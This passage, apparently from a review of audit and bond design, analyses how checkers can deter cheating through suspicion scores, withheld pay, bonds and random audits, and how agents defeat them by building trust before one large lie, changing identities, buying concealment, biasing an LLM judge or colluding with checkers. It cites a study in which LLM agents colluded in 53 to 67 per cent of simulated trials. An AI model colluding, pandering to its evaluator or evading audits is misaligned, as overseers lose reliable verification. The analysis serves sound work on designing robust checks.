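When an agent reports repeatedly, the checker can adjust the audit rate to the agent's record. Shang and colleagues give each operator a suspicion score, which moves a small step towards a new risk signal after each round. The signal combines unusual outputs, changes in workload or response times, and disagreement with other operators on the same query. The score serves as an inexpensive check that uses information from earlier rounds, and the chance of an audit is a base rate plus a multiple of the score.

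The method depends on how much cheating changes the signal. Shang and colleagues measured this with models from the Qwen2.5 family, replacing some answers with those of a smaller or compressed model. In all nine pairs of models, the signal rose fastest at low rates of cheating. For one pair, their fitted curve implies that replacing a tenth of the answers produces about a fifth of the signal produced by replacing all of them. A cheat who could imitate the larger model on every measure would leave no signal, and the checker would have only the base rate to rely on.

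In one calibration with δ = 0.95, a checker needs an audit rate of 0.370 if it ignores suspicion, but a base rate of only 0.145 if it responds to it. An operator who cheats on every job eventually reaches a suspicion score of 0.45, and the checker adds half of that to the base rate, which brings it back to 0.370. Persistent cheats therefore face the same risk of audit under both policies, and the saving comes from auditing honest operators less.

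This calibration does not show that operators would be honest. It sets the bond at 0.3 of the payment for one job, and cheating on that job saves 0.25. A finding of cheating takes at most half the bond, or 0.15, so a single dishonest job would be profitable even if detection were certain. The paper's condition for honesty also counts later penalties, but an operator who cheats once and then stops would never pay them. Shang and colleagues consider a bond of about 120 payments closer to real systems. A bond that large deters steady cheating even at a low base audit rate, so the trade-off between suspicion and base audits disappears.

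### Audits that fall as withheld pay accumulates

In Lin and Zhang's market for computing work, a good record leads to fewer audits, because each unpaid job adds to what the worker can lose. Let r be the payment for a job, which is also the most that cheating can save on it, and let E be the pay withheld so far. With a detection probability of 0.9, cheating doesn't pay if

audit rate × 0.9 × (B + E) ≥ r.

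The rule sets the audit rate at twice this minimum where possible. Without a bond, the market always audits a new worker's first two jobs, then audits the tenth with a probability of 22 per cent and the hundredth with 2.2 per cent. Audits miss one lie in ten, so the first job also needs a bond of about 0.11 of a payment.

Once a worker's withheld pay reaches a week's earnings, it stops growing, and the worker is then audited about 0.32 times a day, however many jobs they do. A worker who does 200 jobs a day reaches that point after about 16 audits, and one who does 20,000 reaches it after about 26.

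Lin and Zhang note that repeated play needs further analysis, but their rule works fairly well on a worker's last day. Someone who leaves after a dishonest job still has a week's pay outstanding, although the amount at risk shrinks each day until the verdict arrives.

### Audits that taper with trust

*Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies a checker that inspects less often because it has come to believe the agent. The agent may be a type that never deceives and the checker a type that always checks, but neither knows the other's type. Both see whether a check takes place, but only a check reveals what the agent did.

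A clean check raises the checker's belief in the agent's honesty from λ to

λ / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − σ)],

where σ is the probability that an agent who is not always honest deceives in that period. If λ starts at 50 per cent and σ stays at 40 per cent, one clean check raises the belief to 62.5 per cent and a second to about 74 per cent. The checker inspects less as the belief rises, since another check is less likely to find anything. The first time it skips a check, however, the agent learns that it is not the kind that always checks.

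The simplest version of the model has a striking formula. Suppose that an agent who passes today's check can look forward to deceiving without punishment in every later period, for a gain of G each time. That future is worth G/(1 − δ) once it begins, and a detected deception today would forfeit it. If the agent keeps today's gain even when caught, deception is no better than honesty when the inspection probability is

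(1 − δ) / δ.

This is about 5.3 per cent at δ = 0.95 and 1 per cent at δ = 0.99. In this version, the agent stays honest today to keep the chance of deceiving safely later. The gain from deceiving cancels out because it is both what tempts the agent to deceive now and what the agent would get by waiting.

Lukyanov also argues that visible probation can support the same pattern of checking as ending the relationship. But probation takes away less of the agent's future. At δ = 0.95, twenty periods of certain inspection remove 64 per cent of that future's value, so the checker needs either a long probation or more frequent inspections. The model also predicts that detected deceptions will cluster after a burst of inspections, so a regulator who sees more violations after an inspection campaign cannot conclude that behaviour has become worse.

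### Trust built up for one large lie

An agent who plans a single large manipulation can first build a good record while earning the usual profit from honest reports. The audit rate that matters is then the one on the day of the lie. All three ways of varying the rate have trouble with this strategy.

Suppose a checker holds a bond of 1,000, and each audit has a 0.9 probability of detecting cheating. The checker audits 5 per cent of a trusted agent's reports and 20 per cent of a persistently suspicious agent's. If detection cancels the gain, cheating is profitable on average for the trusted agent when the gain exceeds 47, and for the suspicious agent when it exceeds 220. However, new suspicion comes too late to help, because it leads to an audit of the next job, which may be honest. The effect is also small. With the settings that Shang and colleagues propose, even the strongest possible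 risk signal raises the chance of that audit only from 1 to 2 per cent. The checker could close this gap by reopening old reports when new suspicion arises, provided that the bond is still in place.

Lin and Zhang's rule fails in a different way. It lowers the audit rate in proportion as withheld pay rises, so the expected penalty for a dishonest job stays at two payments. A worker who does 2,000 jobs a day eventually has 14,000 payments withheld, but the market audits only about one job in 6,300. If someone offers this worker 100 payments to tamper with one answer, the worker gains 98 on average by accepting. Deterring this would take fifty times as many audits, or about 16 a day. Lin and Zhang assume that a dishonest worker saves only the cost of computing, though they mention that the gain could be larger if workers resell customers' prompts. More audits would not deter resale, because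 rerunning a job doesn't show who else has read the prompt.

Lukyanov's taper gives the least protection, at least in its simplest version, where an agent can deceive without punishment as soon as the checker starts to trust it. Qazi's ladder does not address this risk because it excludes gains that grow with the agent's standing. This omission is serious when a good record brings larger jobs, as it often does.

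A safer rule limits how far a good record can reduce audits, depending on the value of the report. Suppose an agent has a bond of 1,000 and future income worth 495, and detection cancels the gain from a lie. A report with a gain at stake of 20 then needs an audit rate of about 1.5 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for an agent with no future income to lose. For a gain of 300, the rates are 18.6 and 25.6 per cent. If the agent might leave after the larger lie, the checker should use the 25.6 per cent rate, because losing future income doesn't deter an agent who already plans to give it up. Trusted agents can then have fewer checks on routine reports, but not on a report valuable enough to make betrayal worthwhile.

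### Returning under a new name

A bad record is a punishment only if the agent has to keep it. Qazi assumes that a provider on probation will return under a new name unless doing so costs at least as much as probation. That cost includes the fee for a new identity, the forfeited bond and any income lost while the old bond remains locked. If identities are free and there is no lock-up, the threat of probation can be worth no more than the bond, so reputation can replace at most half of the bond that would otherwise be necessary. The earlier example, with 10 from the bond and 10 from the ladder, is exactly at this limit.

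Even one half looks too high. In Qazi's model, a provider who fails must replace the forfeited money before working again, whether it keeps its identity or takes a new one, so the forfeiture does not discourage changing identities. If a new identity costs nothing else and starts in good standing, every provider who fails would choose it over probation, and reputation would replace none of the bond.

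The network can remove this advantage by starting everyone on probation. In the example, a newcomer would earn 13.5 in the first period instead of 24.0, the same as a provider who had just failed. Honest newcomers then lose income, though only once, because of the distrust that dishonest ones create.

With the settings Shang and colleagues suggest, a finding costs a newcomer 21.5 per cent of the bond and an operator with a previous finding 50 per cent, so a caught operator who intends to cheat again has good reason to change names. They give a condition meant to prevent this, but it is unreliable because, as stated, it sets a minimum for the system's initial suspicion of newcomers, whereas the proof leads to a maximum.

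Withheld pay deals with new names better than the other methods do. A worker who returns to Lin and Zhang's market under a new name has no withheld pay, and the market audits the first jobs heavily enough that cheating on them is unprofitable too. The market bears the cost of these audits. Someone who opened 1,000 accounts and did two jobs under each would cause 2,000 audits, each costing about as much as the job itself. The low audit load per worker therefore depends on most workers staying long enough to build up withheld pay, or on charging newcomers for their first audits.

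In Lukyanov's model, the agent cannot start again under a new name, because a detected deception either ends the relationship or leads to probation. If it could, the checker would go back to its initial belief and inspect often again. The agent would lose the trust it had built, but this would matter only if rebuilding it took a long time or honest work earned little in the meantime.

Qazi's analysis also requires each piece of hardware to have only one identity, which a network can enforce with a key built into the device. A cheat who wants a new identity must then buy another device, whose price works like an additional bond. But if an importer can register a new company for a few hundred euros, the customs office has to rely on the bond itself or keep a record of the people behind the company.

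## Manipulation of the checks themselves

An importer who returns under a new company name has a clean record but still has to get each false declaration past the checks. So far, the chance of doing so has depended on how often and how well the office inspects. An importer can also spend money to raise that chance, and has more reason to do so when the bond is larger.

### Paying to be harder to catch

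Suppose a forger sells documents and false container walls that no officer will see through, at a price of K. An importer can now lie in two ways. The ordinary lie doesn't pay for gains up to pB/(1 − p), as before. The concealed lie always succeeds and earns G − K, so it doesn't pay for gains up to K. Honesty is the best choice only if neither lie pays, so the safe stake threshold is the smaller of these two limits. It stops rising when the bond reaches

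B = (1 − p)K / p.

With a catch probability of 0.18 and a price of 300, this is about 1,370. A larger bond adds capital cost but no deterrence.

Concealment usually comes in degrees. Let p(n) be the catch probability after the agent has spent n on hiding the lie. If detection cancels the gain, a lie costs the agent an average of

n + p(n)(G + B),

and the agent chooses n to make this total as small as possible. The threshold is the gain that just equals the smallest total. Suppose every 35 spent on concealment halves the catch probability. An agent with a bond of 1,000 and 120 to gain would spend about 70, which cuts the catch probability from 18 to 4.5 per cent, and would just break even.

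| Bond | Threshold without concealment | Perfect concealment costs 300 | Each 35 spent halves the catch probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 110 | 110 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 220 | 220 | 120 |
| 2,000 | 439 | 300 | 153 |
| 10,000 | 2,195 | 300 | 232 |
| 100,000 | 21,951 | 300 | 347 |

In the last column, doubling a large bond adds only about 35 to the threshold, because the agent can halve the catch probability by spending that much more on concealment. More frequent audits have the same weakness. With a bond of 1,000, doubling the audit rate raises the threshold from 120 to 157, whereas it would rise from 220 to about 563 if agents could not hide anything. Checks that make concealment twice as expensive raise the threshold from 120 to 176 without any extra audits.

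Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, studied this problem for polluting firms, after Malik (1990) and others had discussed efforts at concealment. A factory with one illegal outlet among twenty can add twenty clean dummy outlets, which cuts the chance that an inspector testing five outlets finds the illegal one from 25 to 12.5 per cent. American inspectors often have to start outside the fence with remote sensors, which gives a firm a reason to buy more land. One chemical company paid for a long court case, decided by the Supreme Court in 1986, against aerial photography by the Environmental Protection Agency.

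The firm in Heyes's model does not plan to break the rules, but it may have an accidental spill. It spends e on preventing spills and n on being hard to inspect, at a price of k per unit, and tries to minimise

e + kn + s(e)·a·d(t, n)·F.

Here s is the probability of a spill, a is the probability of an inspection, d is the chance that an inspection of thoroughness t leads to a penalty, and F is the fine. A higher fine makes prevention more valuable, but it also encourages concealment, which gives the firm less reason to prevent spills. Heyes proves that the second effect is stronger, so that a higher fine leads to more spills, if each extra unit of concealment cuts the chance of detection by a larger proportion than the one before. If every unit cuts it by the same proportion, as in the halving example, the two effects cancel and the fine changes only how much the firm spends on hiding. More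 frequent inspections have the same effects as higher fines because only the product aF matters to the firm.

In the model of deliberate lies, by contrast, a larger bond may be useless but never lowers the threshold. The results differ because Heyes's firm has to decide how much to hide before it knows whether it will have a spill, while an importer who intends to be honest has no reason to buy false container walls.

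Heyes assumes that more thorough inspections make concealment less effective, so in his model they always help. He therefore recommends fewer, more thorough inspections in industries where firms can choose how easy their plants are to inspect. He also warns against judging a reform too early. A firm can take more care immediately but may not replace its plant for years, so more frequent inspections can look successful until firms open plants that are harder to inspect.

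### Influence over the verdict

An agent who can influence whoever judges the evidence has less need to hide it. Suppose a company asks an adviser which supplier to hire, and later sets the adviser's pay by asking a language model whether the advice was good. If the model reads the adviser's report before it answers, the adviser can earn more by being persuasive than by being accurate. The report is supposed to affect the choice of supplier, but it should have no separate effect on the verdict that determines the pay. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) calculates how much of this separate effect a payment scheme can tolerate.

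The calculation compares the actual verdict with a *reference verdict*, which comes from a process that the adviser's report cannot affect once the company has made its decision. It uses four quantities:

- ε is the largest difference between the actual and reference processes in the probability of any set of verdicts.
- L is the sensitivity of the payment to the verdict. If the payment has a minimum and a maximum, L is at most the difference between them.
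- γ is how much more an honest report earns on average than the best dishonest one, when the reference verdict determines the payment.
- D is the most that the adviser could gain outside the payment by changing the company's decision, for example because the adviser owns shares in a supplier.

Della Penna proves that honesty is the adviser's best choice if

γ > D + 2Lε.

A difference of ε in the probabilities can change an average payment by at most Lε. The factor of two arises because the average payment for the honest report may fall by Lε while the payment for the dishonest one rises by Lε.

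A simple example shows that the full loss can occur. An adviser earns 1 for correctly predicting a yes-or-no verdict and 0 otherwise. The reference verdict is equally likely to be yes or no, so either prediction earns 0.5 on average. If the actual evaluator answers yes 60 per cent of the time regardless of the report, ε is 0.1. Predicting yes then earns 0.6 and predicting no earns 0.4, a difference of 0.2, or 2Lε. The adviser exploits a known bias without influencing the evaluator. If the evaluator has this bias only when the adviser predicts yes, predicting no earns 0.5 and the difference is only 0.1.

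The same reasoning applies to a bond. In the worst case, influence over the verdict lowers a manipulator's catch probability by ε and raises an honest agent's probability of wrongful forfeiture by ε. If detection cancels the gain, the threshold becomes

G* = (p − q − 2ε)B / (1 − p + ε).

With p = 0.18, q = 0.002 and a bond of 1,000, the threshold is 217 without influence and 90 when ε is 0.05. It reaches zero when ε is 0.089, and a larger bond cannot raise it. This is another way to reach Qazi's impossibility result, in which bonds fail because a disguised lie passes the check as often as the truth.

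### What larger payments and random draws can fix

Multiplying all payments by c multiplies both γ and L, but leaves the adviser's outside interest unchanged. The condition for honesty becomes

c(γ − 2Lε) > D.

Suppose L is 100, γ is 30 and the adviser could gain 50 from a supplier. If ε is 0.05, the term in brackets is 20, so payments have to be more than 2.5 times as large. If ε is 0.2, the term is −10 and larger payments make the problem worse. In the example of the biased evaluator, increasing the prize from 1 to 100 raises the profit from pandering from 0.2 to 20. Larger payments can also fail to outweigh outside interests that grow with them, as when a bigger budget makes the supplier's contract more valuable.

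The company can reduce ε by sometimes using the reference verdict. If it does so with probability a, the remaining influence is (1 − a)ε. The required audit rate is

a* = 1 − (γ − D) / (2Lε),

or zero if this is negative. For this formula, γ has to be the advantage from the payment alone. Della Penna's formal definition of γ also subtracts the outside interest, which the formula would then count twice.

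With L at 100, γ at 30, D at 10 and ε at 0.2, the company must use the reference verdict in more than half of all cases. If a reference verdict costs 50 and an ordinary one costs 1, the average cost is about 25.5. Auditing a quarter of cases would cost about half as much but would not guarantee honesty, because the remaining influence could still be worth 30 to the adviser, while the advantage of honesty is 20. Doubling all payments lowers the required rate to 37.5 per cent. Further increases bring the rate closer to 25 per cent but never below it, since at that point the audits are needed only to counter influence over the evaluator.

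The random draw that selects reports for audit must be independent of the case. Suppose half of all reports look unusual, and the company audits 90 per cent of these but only 10 per cent of the rest. The average audit rate is 50 per cent, but an adviser can make a dishonest report look ordinary and face only a 10 per cent chance of audit. The remaining influence is then 0.18, worth up to 36, and honesty is no longer the adviser's best choice. Della Penna suggests using a public source of random numbers or a seed fixed in advance, so that nothing in a report can affect its chance of being audited.

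This seems to conflict with the red flags theorem, which concentrates verification on suspicious reports. The two are compatible if every report is randomly checked at the same required rate and flags only add checks. In the two-tier mechanism, e0 alone must be high enough to deter an agent who can avoid every flag.

The reference verdict must also be independent of the adviser's report. Asking the same language model for a "decision" and then an "evaluation" does not ensure this if the second request includes the report or a summary of it. Tests can reveal the report's influence but cannot prove that it is small when many verdicts are possible. To prove that, the designer can add random noise to the evaluation. If no change to the report can raise the probability of any verdict by a factor of more than 1.1, then ε is at most about 0.09. But the noise also reduces the reward for accurate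 advice.

Using a group's joint decision as the verdict can also weaken each member's incentive to be honest. In one of Della Penna's examples, several advisers receive separate clues about the same fact, all with the same chance of being right. If their pay depends only on the group's decision and the truth, a lie matters only when it changes the majority. With clues that are right 70 per cent of the time, that happens in about 10 per cent of cases with 11 advisers and 0.14 per cent with 51, so honesty earns almost nothing extra in a large group. Paying each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the others keeps honesty's advantage over lying at 0.32 of the payment with 11 advisers and about 0.40 with 51, as long as the others are honest.

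### Buying the checker's silence

Della Penna leaves collusion out of the model and notes that a group may be able to manipulate a scheme that no single adviser can influence. The simplest such group is an agent and a checker. Suppose an officer opens a container declared as plastic shoes and finds leather ones. If the officer reports this, the importer loses the €50,000 bond (B) and the €20,000 gain (G). The importer will therefore pay up to G + B, or €70,000, for the officer's silence. If detection did not cancel the gain, the importer would pay at most B, or €50,000.

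A reward that comes out of the forfeited bond can never match this offer, because the reward is at most B. The threat of punishment has to supply the rest. Suppose an investigator exposes bribes with probability r, after which the officer loses an amount F and the importer loses the bond and the gain after all. If the officer receives R for an honest report, no bribe is large enough for the officer and small enough for the importer when

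R + rF ≥ (1 − r)(G + B).

With a reward of €25,000, the officer's penalty must be at least €20,000 if the investigator exposes half of all bribes, €155,000 if one in five, and €830,000 if one in twenty. Doubling the bond and the reward raises the penalty for one in five to €230,000, so the same bond that deters the importer also increases the penalty needed to keep the officer honest. The penalty could be the loss of the officer's own bond or of a well-paid job, as Becker and Stigler proposed.

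Bribery weakens deterrence even when the importer has to pay for it. If nobody exposes bribes, the importer and the officer might settle on €47,500, halfway between €25,000 and €70,000. At a 30 per cent chance of being caught, a false declaration that would lose the importer €1,000 on average without bribery would then earn €5,750. Deterring it would take a catch probability of 42 per cent instead of 29. The officer might search harder in the hope of bribes, which would partly offset the loss of deterrence.

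Several officers are harder to bribe than one. If three officers open the container and only the first to report the shoes receives the €25,000, each will want at least that much to stay silent. The total is more than the importer will pay, even if nobody investigates bribery. This works only if officers can report each other's silence safely. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) tested something similar on simulated teams of language models that lost a deposit if exposed for colluding. With a deposit of 500, GPT agents colluded 53 per cent of the time when they could report others anonymously and 67 per cent when they could not.

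Agents can also collude with each other. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for detecting false records in supply chains, considers k firms that jointly falsify one event and share the gain g. If each firm has its own bond and detection cancels the gain, each bond must exceed

g(1 − p) / (kp).

If cheating would gain 100 and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, it takes a bond of 400 to deter a single firm. Four firms colluding for the same gain need to post only 100 each, because all four bonds are at risk. But if their cooperation cuts the chance of being caught to 5 per cent, each needs to post 475. Collusion is therefore most dangerous among firms that would otherwise have exposed one another.

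Some collusion stays profitable after the first offence. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) analyses insiders who sell an outsider a tool for decoding secret information. If the tool works in every later round, the penalty must exceed the profit from all of them, whereas a tool that works in only one context needs a much smaller penalty. An officer who sells the rules of the document scan creates the same problem. If the rules are worth €20,000 per shipment and stay in use for 50 shipments, the sale is worth up to €1 million. Changing the rules every ten shipments would cut this to €200,000.

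### A bond adjusted for coalitions

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, try to account for collusion when setting the size of the bond. They propose a blockchain system in which AI agents with different owners work together on "missions". For some tasks, three agents do the same work, and the system accepts a result if at least two of them agree on it. In the model, each honest checker has a 50 per cent chance of detecting manipulation, and each checker has a 12 per cent chance of being willing to collude.

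| Colluding checkers | Probability | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 87.5% |
| One | 27.9% | 75% |
| Two or three | 4.0% | 0% |

The average chance of detection is 80.5 per cent. The system takes about a third of the bond for each finding, so protecting a mission worth $100,000 requires a bond of about $376,000. Taking the whole bond would reduce the required amount to about $124,000. Using five checkers instead of three lowers the bond from $376,000 to $324,000, but the repeated work costs two thirds more. If the checkers' mistakes are perfectly correlated, the average chance of detection drops to 48 per cent and the bond rises to $631,000.

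The average is misleading if an agent can find out who is willing to collude. An agent that waits until two of the three checkers have agreed to help runs no risk, so no bond deters it. Under Ruan and Zhang's assumptions, this opportunity arises in about 4 per cent of missions with three checkers and 1.4 per cent with five. Choosing the checkers at random after the work is finished, and keeping their names secret until they report, would make the opportunity harder to exploit.

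The 12 per cent is also assumed rather than measured. Ruan and Zhang suppose that 90 per cent of agents would collude in a completely open system and that a registration deposit reduces this share. If the deposit has to be twice as large to have the same effect, the average chance of detection falls below 60 per cent and the bond rises to $509,000. They also assume the same probability of collusion whatever the mission's value, although a more valuable mission would support larger bribes. They acknowledge that the bonds in the prototype are so small that they deter cheating only when it would gain less than about ten cents.

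Disputes go to seven human adjudicators, each of whom posts a seventh of the mission's value. A decision needs five of them, so on a $100,000 mission, bribery would put about $71,000 of their money at risk. Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribery is irrational if the gain is no more than 71 per cent of the mission's value, but they set the main bond for an agent who could take the full value. That agent would also have reason to bribe adjudicators to avoid forfeiting about $124,000. For the adjudicators' stakes to outweigh that forfeiture alone, each would have to risk about $25,000 instead of $14,000, even if bribery were always punished.

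### The vote on Ukrainian minerals

The prediction market Polymarket settles disputed questions through UMA, a protocol whose token holders act as the second tier of checking. Proposing or challenging an answer typically requires a $750 bond. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, explains that the first challenge resets the question and a later one can send it to a vote. An answer needs 65 per cent of the voting weight in that vote. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposals, about 1 per cent.

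*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from March 2025 in which this process failed. Traders bet on whether Ukraine would accept an American mineral deal before April, and trading came to about $7 million. No agreement met the market's terms, but a participant proposed "yes". Another participant challenged the proposal, yet the process still settled on "yes", and people who had correctly bet on "no" lost their money.

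The proposer's bond is too small to prevent such an outcome. Once the true answer is clear, contracts on the wrong answer may cost only a cent each, so an attacker can buy a million of them for $10,000 and collect $1 million if the false answer stands. If the attempt fails, the attacker loses $10,000 on the contracts and $750 on the bond. The attempt pays on average if its chance of success is more than about 1.1 per cent, so security depends on the vote.

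UMA's designers intended that buying enough tokens to control the vote would cost more than anyone could gain from it, as Kota reports. Liu and colleagues turn this into a condition on the total value of the tokens that back a vote:

stake ≥ gain / 0.65.

If an attacker could have gained the full $7 million in the minerals market, the vote would have needed about $10.8 million in stake. That figure probably overstates the requirement, because trading volume counts the same contract each time it changes hands. A better upper limit on the gain is *open interest*, the value of outstanding positions. Liu and colleagues compared open interest with the stake available for 3,029 challenged markets and found 24 in which the possible gain exceeded the stake needed to control the vote.

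The other 3,005 markets were not necessarily safe, because an attacker who buys tokens still owns them after the vote. UMA treats the winning answer as correct and penalises those who voted against it, so a dishonest majority keeps its stake and the honest minority pays the penalty. The majority loses mainly if the token's price falls. Suppose attackers hold $6.5 million of the $10 million at stake and the resulting scandal lowers the price by 10 per cent. They lose $650,000, so any false answer that earns them more than that is profitable. The lower price also makes the next attack cheaper.

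Large holders may not need to buy any tokens. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, five wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of UMA's votes and thirteen controlled more than 65 per cent. The five could therefore block any answer, and the thirteen could impose one. One person may own several wallets, so even fewer people may have been in control. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) warns that low participation can also leave the outcome to a small group.

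A voter with no money in the market may also follow the large holders. If those holders appear to support "yes", voting "no" risks a penalty even when "no" is true. *SoK* cites the minerals market as an example of this danger. In Della Penna's terms, the voters collectively write the verdict by which the system judges them, and a coalition with 65 per cent of the votes has complete influence over it. The accounts of the minerals market show that the answer was wrong and that voting power was concentrated, but not that anyone bribed voters or voted "yes" to profit from contracts.

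Since then, a newer UMA contract has made it possible to restrict who may propose answers. Nechepurenko describes an approved list of proposers as the current default but cautions that this default does not show who could propose answers in each past case. The restriction could prevent many disputes, since Liu and colleagues found that more than half of challenges concerned answers proposed too early. But it does not make the vote harder to corrupt. Token holders still decide disputes, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), which covers trades up to September 2026.

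Liu and colleagues propose adding an independent reviewer after the vote. The market would pay out immediately, but the voters' stakes would stay locked while anyone could post a bond and appeal. If the reviewer found that the majority had voted for a false answer, those voters would lose their stakes, which would be used to compensate traders. In simulations based on past disputes, a reward of $120 attracted enough voters in 99 per cent of the markets that had enough stake available, if checking the answer cost each voter about $1. If checking cost $4, the reward had to be about $480, which is still less than one forfeited $750 bond.

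A voter's stake also has to cover every market in which the same tokens are at risk. In one of the paper's examples, a voter with a stake of 1 can support either of two markets that each require 0.6, but not both, because together they require 1.2. The same problem arises when an agent uses one bond to back many reports.

The proposal assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer always decides correctly. Attackers keep their gain because the payout stands, and the required stake rises as review becomes less reliable. If only 80 per cent of false results led to forfeiture, protecting a gain of $7 million would require about $13.5 million in stake rather than $10.8 million. The voters who control 65 per cent of that larger stake would have about $8.8 million to lose and could offer the reviewer up to that amount to rule in their favour.

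## Tests with people and with language models

The models so far assume that the importer chooses whatever pays best on average. Experiments can test three consequences of this assumption. If agents are risk-neutral and keep their gains, only the product of the catch probability and the penalty should matter to them. They should also switch from honesty to manipulation as soon as the gain passes the threshold. If the checker cannot commit to an audit rate, a heavier penalty should lead to fewer checks but no less manipulation.

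### Larger fines or more inspections

Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, tested whether compliance depends only on the product of the inspection probability and the fine. In the experiment, 139 students at the University of Queensland each decided 30 times whether to comply with a regulation. Complying had a fixed cost, while violators paid a fine if inspected and nothing otherwise. Friesen varied the cost, the inspection probability and the fine, and paid each student for one randomly chosen decision.

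Raising either the inspection probability or the fine on its own increased compliance. Other comparisons kept the average fine constant, as between a 40 per cent chance of paying $5 and a 20 per cent chance of paying $10. A risk-neutral person would treat these alike, but the students did not. Where complying cost more than the average fine, more frequent inspections with smaller fines significantly reduced compliance in six of ten comparisons and significantly increased it in one. Friesen estimated that each extra percentage point of inspection probability, with the fine cut to keep the average constant, lowered the chance of compliance by almost one percentage point.

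Risk aversion explains most of this. Before the main task, the students chose between safer and riskier lotteries, and 83 per cent made risk-averse choices. Those who chose more safe lotteries complied more often. When complying cost less than the average fine, risk-averse people should comply whatever the mix of inspections and fines, and the mix made no significant difference in four of six such comparisons.

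Friesen describes an experiment by Block and Gerety (1995) in which students responded more to larger fines and prisoners more to a higher chance of detection. In Becker's theory, the prisoners' behaviour would imply a liking for risk, but a questionnaire on hypothetical gambles found no difference between the two groups. The result is a reason for caution about combining very large bonds with very rare audits, because people who join a market to cheat may resemble the prisoners more than the students.

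Results from experiments with real theft are less uniform. In *Theft and Deterrence* (2011), Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser let high school and college students steal money from each other anonymously. The students stole more often when there was more to take, and less often when the penalty or the chance of being caught was higher. In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis* (2012), however, stronger deterrents led people to steal more on average, except when the deterrents were very strong. According to the paper, selfish participants behaved as Becker predicts, but weak deterrents made fair-minded ones steal more. This fits Dickens and colleagues' suspicion that demanding a bond damages morale. A bond too small to deter selfish agents could make the others less honest.

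Two further studies cast doubt on multiplying the detection probability by the fine. *Deterrence Effects of Fine and Non-Fine Penalties* (2021), a laboratory experiment in Indonesia, found that the presence of inspections and penalties deterred violations more than their size did. *Integrating theories of law obedience* examined six kinds of minor offence and found that the effects of the detection probability and the expected fine were mostly additive. If the two multiplied, as in the formula, a larger fine would matter most where detection was likely and not at all where it was impossible. People also obeyed the law much more than the payoffs alone would predict.

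### A gradual threshold

The safe stake threshold implies that every agent switches from honesty to lying as soon as the stake rises above it. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, looked for such a sudden switch. They used Harrington's (1988) model of why firms obey regulations even when inspections are rare and fines are small.

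The 114 participants, all students at Purdue University, each made 61 decisions. Some started in a lenient group, with a 20 per cent chance of inspection and a fine of 50, and others in a strict group, with a 50 per cent chance and a fine of 300. Anyone caught violating the rule in the lenient group moved to the strict one. Anyone in the strict group who passed an inspection had either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of moving back. The table shows how often people in the strict group violated the rule.

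| Cost of complying | Chance of moving back after passing an inspection | Predicted violations | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |

Violations rose steadily where the model predicts a jump from 0 to 100 per cent. Every participant violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15 per cent of the time, so the steady rise was not the result of some participants always being honest and others never being honest.

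Cason and Gangadharan explain the pattern with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when mistakes are cheap. If lying pays x more than honesty on average, the probability of lying is

1 / (1 + e^(−x/μ))

where a larger μ means more mistakes. They also allowed for risk aversion, but their best estimate of it was zero.

In this model, G* is the gain at which half of all agents lie. Suppose the bond is 1,000, the catch probability is 0.18, detection cancels the gain, and μ is 50. G* is still 220, but the share of agents who lie falls below 5 per cent only when the gain is below about 40. Keeping that share at 5 per cent for a gain of 220 would require a bond of about 1,820. The value of μ for a real market is unknown. A compliance cost of 200 reduced a participant's earnings by only about 13 US cents, so people with more to lose might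 make fewer mistakes.

The experiment also gives some support to Qazi's idea of a ladder. When complying cost 200, the average fine in the strict group was only 150, so the fine alone did not make complying worthwhile. Even so, 63 per cent of that group complied when passing an inspection gave them a 90 per cent chance of returning to the lenient group, compared with 51 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent. This better behaviour did not carry over to the lenient group, where participants violated between 73 and 93 per cent of the time unless complying was almost free.

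Cason and Gangadharan also describe an earlier tax experiment by Alm and colleagues (1993), in which a failed audit led to audits of either later or earlier periods. Auditing later periods worked less well, because people could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly for the next two periods, whereas they could not escape an audit of what they had already filed. This supports reopening old reports after a lie is discovered, if the records still exist.

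### Inspectors who decide for themselves

Friesen's students and those at Purdue faced fixed inspection probabilities, as they would if the checker could commit to a rate in advance. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), other participants decided whether to inspect, so the experiment could test Tsebelis's claim that heavier penalties don't reduce crime.

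The 196 participants first earned money in a quiz, so later fines came out of money they already held, rather like a bond. Half of them could then steal from each other, and the other half could inspect. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspecting cost 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. A thief who was caught kept the 5 points but paid a fine, which was 6 points in half of the 30 periods and 25 in the rest. Some sessions began with the small fine and others with the large one.

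In the mixed equilibrium, people steal half the time whatever the fine, because an inspection costs half of what a successful one earns. Inspectors should check 83 per cent of the time under the small fine and 20 per cent under the large one. In an early analysis of this experiment, Rauhut (2006), in *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, estimated the actual effects of the larger fine:

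| | Predicted change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 0 points | −21 points |
| Inspections | −63 points | −15 points |

Inspectors inspected less under the larger fine, but the reduction was much smaller than it should have been. They inspected too often under the large fine, which made theft unprofitable, and too rarely under the small fine, which made it profitable. The larger fine therefore deterred thieves largely because inspectors did not cut back enough. Rauhut and Junker compared the results with simulated players and concluded that people misjudge what others are doing and make random errors in their decisions.

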